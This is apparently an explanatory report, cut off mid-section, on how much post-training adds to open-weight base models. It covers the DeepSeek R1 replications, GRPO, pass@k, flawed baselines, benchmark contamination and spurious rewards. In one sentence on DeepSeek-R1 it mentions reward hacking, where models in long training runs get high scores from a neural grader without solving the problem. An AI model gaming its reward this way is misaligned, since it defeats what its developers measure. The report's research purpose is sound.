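# How much capability post-training can add to existing open base models

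## What is fixed in an open base model, and what can still be changed?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Moonshot AI with Kimi, publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called open-weight, even if its training data and code are private.

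Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, train it further or build software around it, but very few can repeat the first training run that produced it. How much capability people can add without repeating that run matters to every open developer who lacks a large cluster. It also matters for safety, because a developer cannot take back published weights. For this reason, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) argues that anyone judging whether a model is safe to release should allow for the capabilities that later improvements might add.

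### From random numbers to a working model

A new model starts with random weights. In pretraining, its developer feeds it a vast corpus of web pages, papers and code, and at each position an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

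L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is the i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. The result is a base model. It has most of the knowledge that the finished product will have, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, because web pages contain both.

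Two projects have documented the whole process in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a model of 375 billion parameters that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

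Both teams then continued training their models to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen data. This is called mid-training, or continued pretraining when done to an existing model. The Olmo 3 team used about 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then another 100 billion that included many long documents. The K2-Horizon team used 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth as many as in pretraining, and over four stages extended the model's context, the text it can take in at once, to 512,000 tokens. Mid-training changes a model's relative strengths and lengthens its context.

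Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same mechanism but changes the training text again, this time to prompts with good answers, which the model learns to reproduce. The model picks up a tone, a format and the habit of following instructions. If the answers contain worked solutions, it also picks up the habit of writing out a reasoning trace before answering. When a stronger model writes the answers, this is called distillation. The K2 Team's fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, open-weight models from two other companies, generated most of the examples. Ettinger and colleagues added a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to push the model toward the better ones.

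Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does without examples to copy. It needs only tasks whose answers a program can check: a sum comes out right or it doesn't, a code patch passes its tests or fails them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, sums it up as checking the destination and skipping the path. The training software samples a group of attempts at one problem, scores each attempt 1 or 0, and then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. A common version of the algorithm gives attempt i the weight

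Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ the group's average and σ the standard deviation within the group. Say that two attempts in eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a push of +1.7 and each failure one of −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out what follows: the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that give this method nothing to work with.

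Reinforcement learning can change quite mundane things, such as how often a model makes invalid tool calls. The K2 Team trained one copy of its model on office tasks that required running code and delivering finished files. At the start, 32.2% of its runs contained a malformed tool call or a call to a tool that did not exist. Almost all of these errors disappeared within 30 training steps, and the rate ended at 0.10%. The average task score rose more gradually, from 69.3% to 80.3%.

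The order of the post-training stages can vary. Ettinger and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning last. The K2 Team began with reinforcement learning, training a separate copy of the model for each of five kinds of task, then merged the copies into one set of weights and fine-tuned the result. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no supervised stage.

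### What "frozen" means

In this report, the set of pretrained models is fixed, so nobody trains a new one from random weights. Any later step is still allowed, including more next-token training, fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning and merging several trained copies. These steps all change the weights, but the architecture and number of parameters normally stay the same. This is a looser sense of "frozen" than the usual engineering one, in which nothing updates the weights.

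Only scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged. A scaffold, or harness, is the code around a model. It writes the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores the model's notes and sends the results back for another round. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

One practical reason to draw the line at pretraining is that developers have to live with mistakes made there, whereas they can soon redo post-training. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a 30-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch, compares the two. A frontier pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time, and most projects can complete only one at full length. A post-training experiment can take a few hours, and a team may run hundreds.

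An open base model's weights can still be changed, but some changes are hard to make. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis, describes models as highly data-inefficient at learning new facts from a small specialised corpus after pretraining. Yang's remedy is to have a language model expand the corpus into a much larger and more varied one, then continue pretraining on the expanded corpus.

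Continued pretraining can be very large. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, put Kimi K2.5 through a long stage of it before any reinforcement learning. *It's All Training* (2026) cites another group that trained Llama 3.1 8B on a trillion tokens of synthetic study material, nearly a fifth of the number Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on. This still counts as work on an existing base model, since the weights came from somebody else's run, but it goes some way toward making a new one.

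Practitioners also disagree on where pretraining ends. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, counts mid-training as post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model, so the same 100 billion tokens can be classed either way. *It's All Training* removes the distinction by training its models in one stage on a single synthetic corpus full of questions, answers and reasoning, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

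Developers also now use some kinds of data earlier in training that they used to save for post-training. Olmo 3's mid-training data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. K2-Horizon's included records of agents at work from the first stage of mid-training, and *No Second Run* reports 134 billion tokens of agentic data inside what its developers call pretraining. A base model released in 2026 may therefore have already been trained on much of what an earlier project would have had to add. If a few days of reinforcement learning then improve it greatly, some of that improvement is due to the earlier data.

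### Base model or starting checkpoint?

The word "base" causes even more confusion, because authors use it for whatever model they started from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, has a column headed "Base Model" that includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Cai and colleagues describe results "across Qwen, Llama, and DeepSeek base models", but only one of their five models, Qwen2.5-7B, is a base model in the strict sense. Two are instruction-tuned and one is a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, got its reasoning by distillation from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), though its name doesn't show this.

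Alibaba did not release a base version of Qwen3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so anyone who wants to build on that model must start from the post-trained version.

What an experiment shows can depend on which earlier model is used as the baseline. DeepCoder-14B is a programming model made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-14B on about 800,000 examples. Comparing DeepCoder with Qwen2.5-14B would attribute the effects of DeepSeek's distillation to DeepCoder's reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with the distilled model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison and lists the distilled model in a table column headed "Start Model".

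From here on, "base model" means a model after pretraining and before any training stage devoted to following instructions or reasoning at length. Olmo 3 Base fits only a loose reading of this definition because of what was in its mid-training. A project's "starting checkpoint" is the published weights it begins from, whether or not they are a base model. Every result below is listed with its starting checkpoint.

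### Measuring a gain

The simplest measure of capability is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt (p = 0.02), its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If training then raises p to 0.5, pass@1 rises by 48 points, but pass@128 rises by less than 8 because it was already close to 100%. A rise in pass@128 indicates that training has brought a new problem within reach only if p was previously zero, or so small that no realistic number of attempts would have found a solution.

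Benchmark scores are averages over many problems, so they can hide the difference between problems a model sometimes solves and problems it never solves. A model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With 128 attempts per problem, the first model scores practically 100% and the second still scores 50%.

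In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one success. With one success in 32 samples, pass@8 comes to exactly 25%. Putting 1/32 into the simpler formula would give 22%, which is slightly too low on average. Yue and colleagues stress that they use pass@k to find the edge of what a model can solve and not to judge how useful it is. A user with 128 answers still has to know which one is right.

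Compute-equivalent gain allows improvements to be compared across unrelated benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then measure it again with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the compute that would have been needed to reach the second score through more pretraining alone. The gain is C′/C. If a technique helps as much as five times the training compute would have, its gain is 5.

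Often the published data allow only a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is above 20. Such figures do not carry over to other tasks. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned model, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

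### What "more capability" can mean

Someone who reports that post-training made a model more capable may have any of three things in mind.

Post-training can make a model more reliable, so that it fails less often at tasks it could already do sometimes. Small gains in reliability matter a lot on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error about 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time, which looks like a new ability to the user.

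Another is reach, meaning that the model now solves tasks it previously failed on every attempt, even with a large budget of attempts. Reliability and reach often rise together. During the K2 Team's reinforcement learning on office work, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. The team concluded that most of the gain came from concentrating success into the first attempt, but that the range of tasks the model could solve had also grown. These scores are on the training tasks, and the early and late figures come from different batches of them, so the comparison calls for some caution.

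The last is standing relative to the frontier, the best that any model can do at a given date. This depends on other developers' models as much as on one's own, so a developer can double a model's reliability and still fall behind if the frontier moves faster. After light fine-tuning on 6 billion tokens, the model in *No Second Run* had the highest average on four agentic benchmarks among the models its developers compared it with. Those models were roughly the same size as it, however, so the result doesn't show that it matched the frontier.

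Researchers disagree about how post-training produces these gains. On the elicitation view, it draws out and strengthens behaviour that the model already learned in pretraining. Interconnects compares this to a Formula 1 team spending a season getting more speed out of the chassis and engine it started with. On this view, the base model limits how capable the final model can be, and post-training determines how close it gets to that limit.

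On the learning view, post-training can also teach skills that the base model lacked, through large sets of worked examples, a stronger teacher or enough trial and error. Cai and colleagues argue this for reinforcement learning with a little guidance from a teacher model. If they are right, further training can raise the limit on what the model can do.

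## How much did reinforcement learning add in the R1 replications?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first training it on worked examples, a method researchers now call zero RL. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and other groups soon tried the method on smaller public models. Their runs were the first broad test of how much reinforcement learning can add to a base model pretrained by someone else.

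### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A fixed prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Simple rules set the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. For code, a compiler ran the solution against test cases. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to having the tags in place. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, models in long training runs tend to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

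Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's answers grew longer during training, and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

The scores of 15.6% and 77.9% are pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the final score to 86.7%.

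DeepSeek acknowledges that the mathematical and programming content in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The data consisted of web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English within one answer, and its training had covered little besides problems with checkable answers. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

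- fine-tuning on thousands of readable reasoning traces, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's output (AIME 59.0%);
- reinforcement learning on reasoning problems (74.0%);
- a larger round of fine-tuning that also covered writing and general questions (78.1%);
- more reinforcement learning, now with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness as well (79.8%).

After all this work, R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). It improved much more on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions (from 46.6% to 83.3%), and on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code (from 12.2% to 53.3%). Reinforcement learning on the bare base model had produced nearly all of R1's skill at contest mathematics, and the rest of the pipeline mostly made that skill usable.

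### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Both models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below its group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the eight weights add up to zero. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). A rarer success therefore gets a larger weight, such as +3.87 for a single correct answer in 16.

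The training software then adjusts the model to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL ) ],

where G is the size of the group, Aᵢ is the weight of answer i, and ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to that answer divided by the probability it gave when it wrote it. At the start ρᵢ is 1. Increasing J means making answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less so. The clipping stops any one answer from moving the model too far. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable than it was. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

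When all eight answers are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the first part of the formula vanishes, so an attempt that failed at the last line counts the same as gibberish. Only the drift penalty is left, and it holds no information about the problem. (A group with eight correct answers also has weights of zero, but there the model has less to learn.)

How often a group of attempts contains at least one success depends on the base model. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, a group of 16 will contain a success 81% of the time. If it solves the problem on 1% of attempts, the figure is only 15%, and most of the computation spent on that problem is wasted.

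GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and needs less compute. PPO trains another network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek compared them on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual settings, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned one parameter. Several replications used PPO successfully, so GRPO was probably not what made R1-Zero work.

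### The open replications

DeepSeek released its models' weights and described its method, but repeating the training also required code and data. TinyZero, a small codebase that Jiayi Pan and colleagues put online in January 2025, was among the first attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on Countdown, a game whose players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from a low level to about 60%.

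Two larger projects started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that DeepSeek had also used for zero RL. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a deliberately simple recipe of PPO with rule-based rewards and no drift penalty. Its model beat DeepSeek's run on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports 50% on AIME 2024 with a modified GRPO, also beating DeepSeek's run, in half the steps. Both teams released their code and data.

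In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO, using the same hyperparameters and about 8,000 school and competition problems for each, and rewarding only correct answers. All ten models improved. The team found that problems had to suit the base model's ability and that training failed when they were too hard, as expected, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

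The table gives the main results. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. The Open-Reasoner-Zero scores come from a later test in *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The gain for DAPO is approximate because its starting score comes from Zeng and colleagues' test of the same base model.

| Project | Starting checkpoint | Training | Before → after |
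|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO, 10,400 steps | AIME 2024: 15.6% → 77.9% |
| TinyZero code, run by Gandhi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO, 250 steps | Countdown: low → about 60% |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO, a tenth of the steps in DeepSeek's 32B run | MATH-500: 10.8% → 91.4% |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | modified GRPO, half the steps in DeepSeek's 32B run | AIME 2024: about 4.5% → 50% |
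| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, about 8,000 problems | AIME 2024: 4.5% → 27.2%; MATH-500: 68.6% → 82.4% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Mistral-Small-24B | same | AIME 2024: 0.5% → 13.1%; MATH-500: 43.6% → 70.6% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Qwen2.5-7B | same | AIME 2024: 0.3% → 15.6%; MATH-500: 64.6% → 78.2% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Llama-3.1-8B | same | AIME 2024: 0.2% → 0.2%; MATH-500: 13.6% → 23.0% |

The rows for Qwen2.5-32B give the same base model two different starting scores on MATH-500, 10.8% and 68.6%, because the studies prompted it differently. Kou and colleagues used Open-Reasoner-Zero's own prompt template, and they note that the untrained model does badly under it. Zeng and colleagues used a prompt that suited the model better. The gain to 91.4% is about 81 points measured from 10.8%, but about 23 points measured from 68.6%. The rest of the apparent gain is the model learning to answer properly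 under an unfamiliar prompt, which a user could have achieved without any training by changing the prompt. The starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also differ, at 16.9% in one study and 63.6% in the other. A large before-and-after difference for a base model therefore means little unless one knows how the model was prompted at the start.

This problem affects AIME less, because the 32-billion-parameter base model scored only 4.5% even with the better prompt. AIME scores depended heavily on the training recipe. Training on 8,000 fairly easy problems raised the base model's score to about 27%, while DAPO's larger effort raised the same model's score to 50%.

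Two other well-known projects, DeepScaleR and Open-R1, are often listed with these, but neither simply repeats R1-Zero. DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and its makers announced that the resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview. The distilled model could already reason at length, so the result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025 to reproduce all of R1, including the fine-tuning stages.

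### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, and both solved almost nothing on AIME before reinforcement learning. Afterward, Qwen scored 15.6% and Llama still scored only 0.2%. Llama did improve on easier problems, doubling its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 39.7% to 79.2%.

Qwen began far ahead on MATH-500, so its greater mathematical ability might explain this. Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown partly to avoid that explanation, as the game needs search and planning but very little mathematical knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically, and both began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

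The team then looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four habits more often than Llama-3.2-3B did, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times its size. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this explains the gap, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that already turns up in some successful attempts.

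To test the idea, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. They briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, a step called priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama primed with examples of backtracking matched or outperformed Qwen. Two control versions of Llama, one primed with empty reasoning and the other with filler of the same length as the real examples, stayed at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

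Llama did as well when primed only with solutions that reached the wrong answer as it did when primed with correct solutions. It can't have learned the right answers from the incorrect solutions, so it most likely learned a way of working through a problem.

Priming on Countdown solutions might have helped only with Countdown, so the team also tried continued pretraining on general mathematical text. They picked out web documents that showed the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this Llama also matched Qwen. Another copy, trained on the same amount of text without the habits, improved little. For comparison, the first part of Olmo 3's mid-training used about 12,000 times as many tokens. In this experiment, a small amount of extra training fixed what held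 Llama back, without a new base model.

The experiment covers one game and models of 3 billion parameters, and other evidence suggests that the habits need not be common at the start. Zeng and colleagues found that in Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50% during reinforcement learning, with no priming at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, verification and the systematic listing of cases became three to four times as common. Reinforcement learning can apparently amplify a habit from a very low level in some models, while a small model may never produce enough successful examples to get going. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B hardly changed in these respects, since they had the habits from the outset. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of synthetic data in Qwen's pretraining. (Whether Qwen had also seen some of the test problems is a separate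 doubt.)

When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on conventional worked solutions before reinforcement learning, it performed worse than it did with reinforcement learning alone. Conventional solutions go straight to the answer, and a model that has learned to imitate them explores less. The examples that helped Llama, by contrast, included false starts and corrections.

The best-known anecdote about R1-Zero is that during training it began to write "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment" in which the model had taught itself to reflect. Kou and colleagues examined 18 zero-RL runs on base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Most of the models that do use the word got it from mid-training or from fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so it is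 poor evidence of what reinforcement learning has taught. This doesn't contradict the rise in verification that Zeng and colleagues saw, because a model can check its work without writing "wait".

### Results from 2026

The 2025 replications used base models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a trillion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Ant Group, using 320 Nvidia H200 processors. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026. The team then collected the model's shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, fine-tuned the original base model on them and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. This raised the score to 92.5% without using human-written solutions or imitating a stronger model.

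This is the strongest zero-RL result so far, and it is fairly close to the best models in the same comparison, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 98.3%. The gap is wider on harder problems, at 78.1% against 96.7% on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. The published scores begin after the first round of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the training added in total.

Size clearly helped. In the first round, a sister model with 104 billion parameters reached 71.7% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, while the trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% after 3,600. But the simple recipes of 2025 needed changes. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In tests on the smaller model, this mismatch made training fail within about 800 steps until the team corrected for it. Removing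 the drift penalty also made the reward collapse, though Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained successfully without one. As the problems got harder, simple answer matching became unreliable, so the team had another language model compare each answer with the reference.

Ring-Zero, however, is not fully open. Tang and colleagues describe their method and settings in detail but do not release everything needed to repeat the run. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how much AI developers disclose, lists public weights for the related models Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T but marks their pretraining data as undisclosed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) provides more tools for others to build on, with training environments, software and baseline GRPO runs, but the shared starting checkpoint is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that has already been through distillation.

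Olmo 3 RL-Zero, from the end of 2025, is still the clearest fully open case of reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model. Ettinger and colleagues released the reinforcement learning data and code and the base model's training data, and they removed any reinforcement learning data that overlapped with earlier training. In tests by Kou and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version rose from 52.3% to 84.9% on MATH-500.

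Kou and colleagues also tested the model's earlier checkpoints, which are public too. The model scored 0.1% after the main stage of pretraining, 35.7% after mid-training on mathematics, code and reasoning, and 51.2% after the final stage with long documents. The near-zero score probably reflects a failure to answer in the expected form more than a total lack of mathematical ability. Even so, reinforcement learning added about 33 points to the base model, compared with about 51 from the two stages just before it.

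## How much of the reported gain is real?

A gain such as Olmo 3 RL-Zero's 33 points on MATH-500 is the difference between two test scores, so an error in either score carries over to the gain. In 2025 several groups rechecked published gains from reinforcement learning. Many shrank and some vanished, but a few held up well.

### Starting scores that are too low

A base model can score badly just because an unfamiliar prompt leads it to answer in the wrong form, as happened with Qwen2.5-32B in the R1 replications. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same MATH-500 problems in four ways. It scored 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 prompt, 50.6% with Qwen's own prompt, 61.6% with four worked examples before the question, and 69.0% with the question alone. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions joined directly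 to their answers, so adding any text around the question makes it perform worse.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's starting scores with those in Alibaba's own releases or in standardised tests. Most of the papers reported far too low a score for the untrained model, and in quite a few cases the trained model's score was below what the untrained model achieved when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models, so a better test might have raised those models' scores too. Their comparison therefore shows that the size of the gains is unknown, but not that there were none.

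In one of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. In the conference version, they attribute only 8.6 of those 37.6 points to anything beyond correcting the answer format. They also found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set of problems.

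Low baselines can also come from faulty software. Several papers had reported that blending fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed silently dropped all but the first slice of each batch. Fixing this and a smaller bug raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0% on average. With working software, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of the best blended method at 53.2%.

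### What thirty questions can show

AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has probability p of solving a typical question of this kind, the standard error of its score on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 30 questions, the standard error is 8.4 points at a score of 30% and 9.1 points at 50%. A 95% confidence interval around a score of 30% therefore runs from about 14% to 46%. If two models are each tested once on separate sets of 30 questions and both score around 30%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or nearly 12 points.

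Some of this error comes from the model's random choice of tokens, and the rest from which 30 questions the examiners happened to set. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the randomness by testing nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points on the small benchmarks. Changing the temperature, which controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.

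Averaging many runs reduces the error due to randomness between runs, but not the error due to the choice of questions. In ten runs on AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so randomness leaves an error of about 1.5 points in the average. The formula gives a total error of 8.3 points for a single run. Subtracting the square of the 4.8 points due to randomness from the square of that total, then taking the square root, leaves about 6.7 points due to the choice of questions. Two models tested on the same questions share much of this error, so comparing them with each other is safer than generalising from either score.

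Liu and colleagues were careful about prompts, but they reported a score from only one run: 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 questions out of 30, for their trained model, Oat-Zero-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it with ten seeds and got an average of 28.0%, or between eight and nine questions. The untrained model averaged 20.7% in the same tests, so Oat-Zero still gained about 7 points.

### Problems the model had already seen

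MATH-500 has more questions and so less noise, but its problems and their solutions were on the web long before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen completed 0.0%.

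AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differ in the same way. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Most of the R1 replications reported results on AIME 2024.

Contamination does not by itself make a gain false, since the untrained model has seen the problems too. It matters because training may then raise the score by making the model better at recalling answers. To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of a chosen length, and they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The answers have long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the reward was a sliding scale,

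r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b the true one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Performance on held-out expressions rose steadily, and the trained model's average reward passed the best that the untrained model had achieved in 16 tries. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards can therefore produce a gain that memory cannot explain, at least in multi-step arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass its own best-of-16 mark under the same training.

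Training data can also be free of test questions and still closely resemble the test. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter network from random weights, without pretraining, on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers. The dataset's makers had removed anything close to a benchmark problem. The network scored 74.4% on MATH-500, compared with 90.1% for a pretrained model given the same fine-tuning. Its skill at this type of problem is real, but the score is not evidence of general ability.

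### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO, comparing correct rewards with deliberately flawed ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had gained 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 when only answers matching a wrong label were rewarded, 21.4 when a coin toss decided the reward, and 13.8 when any answer in the requested box was rewarded, right or wrong.

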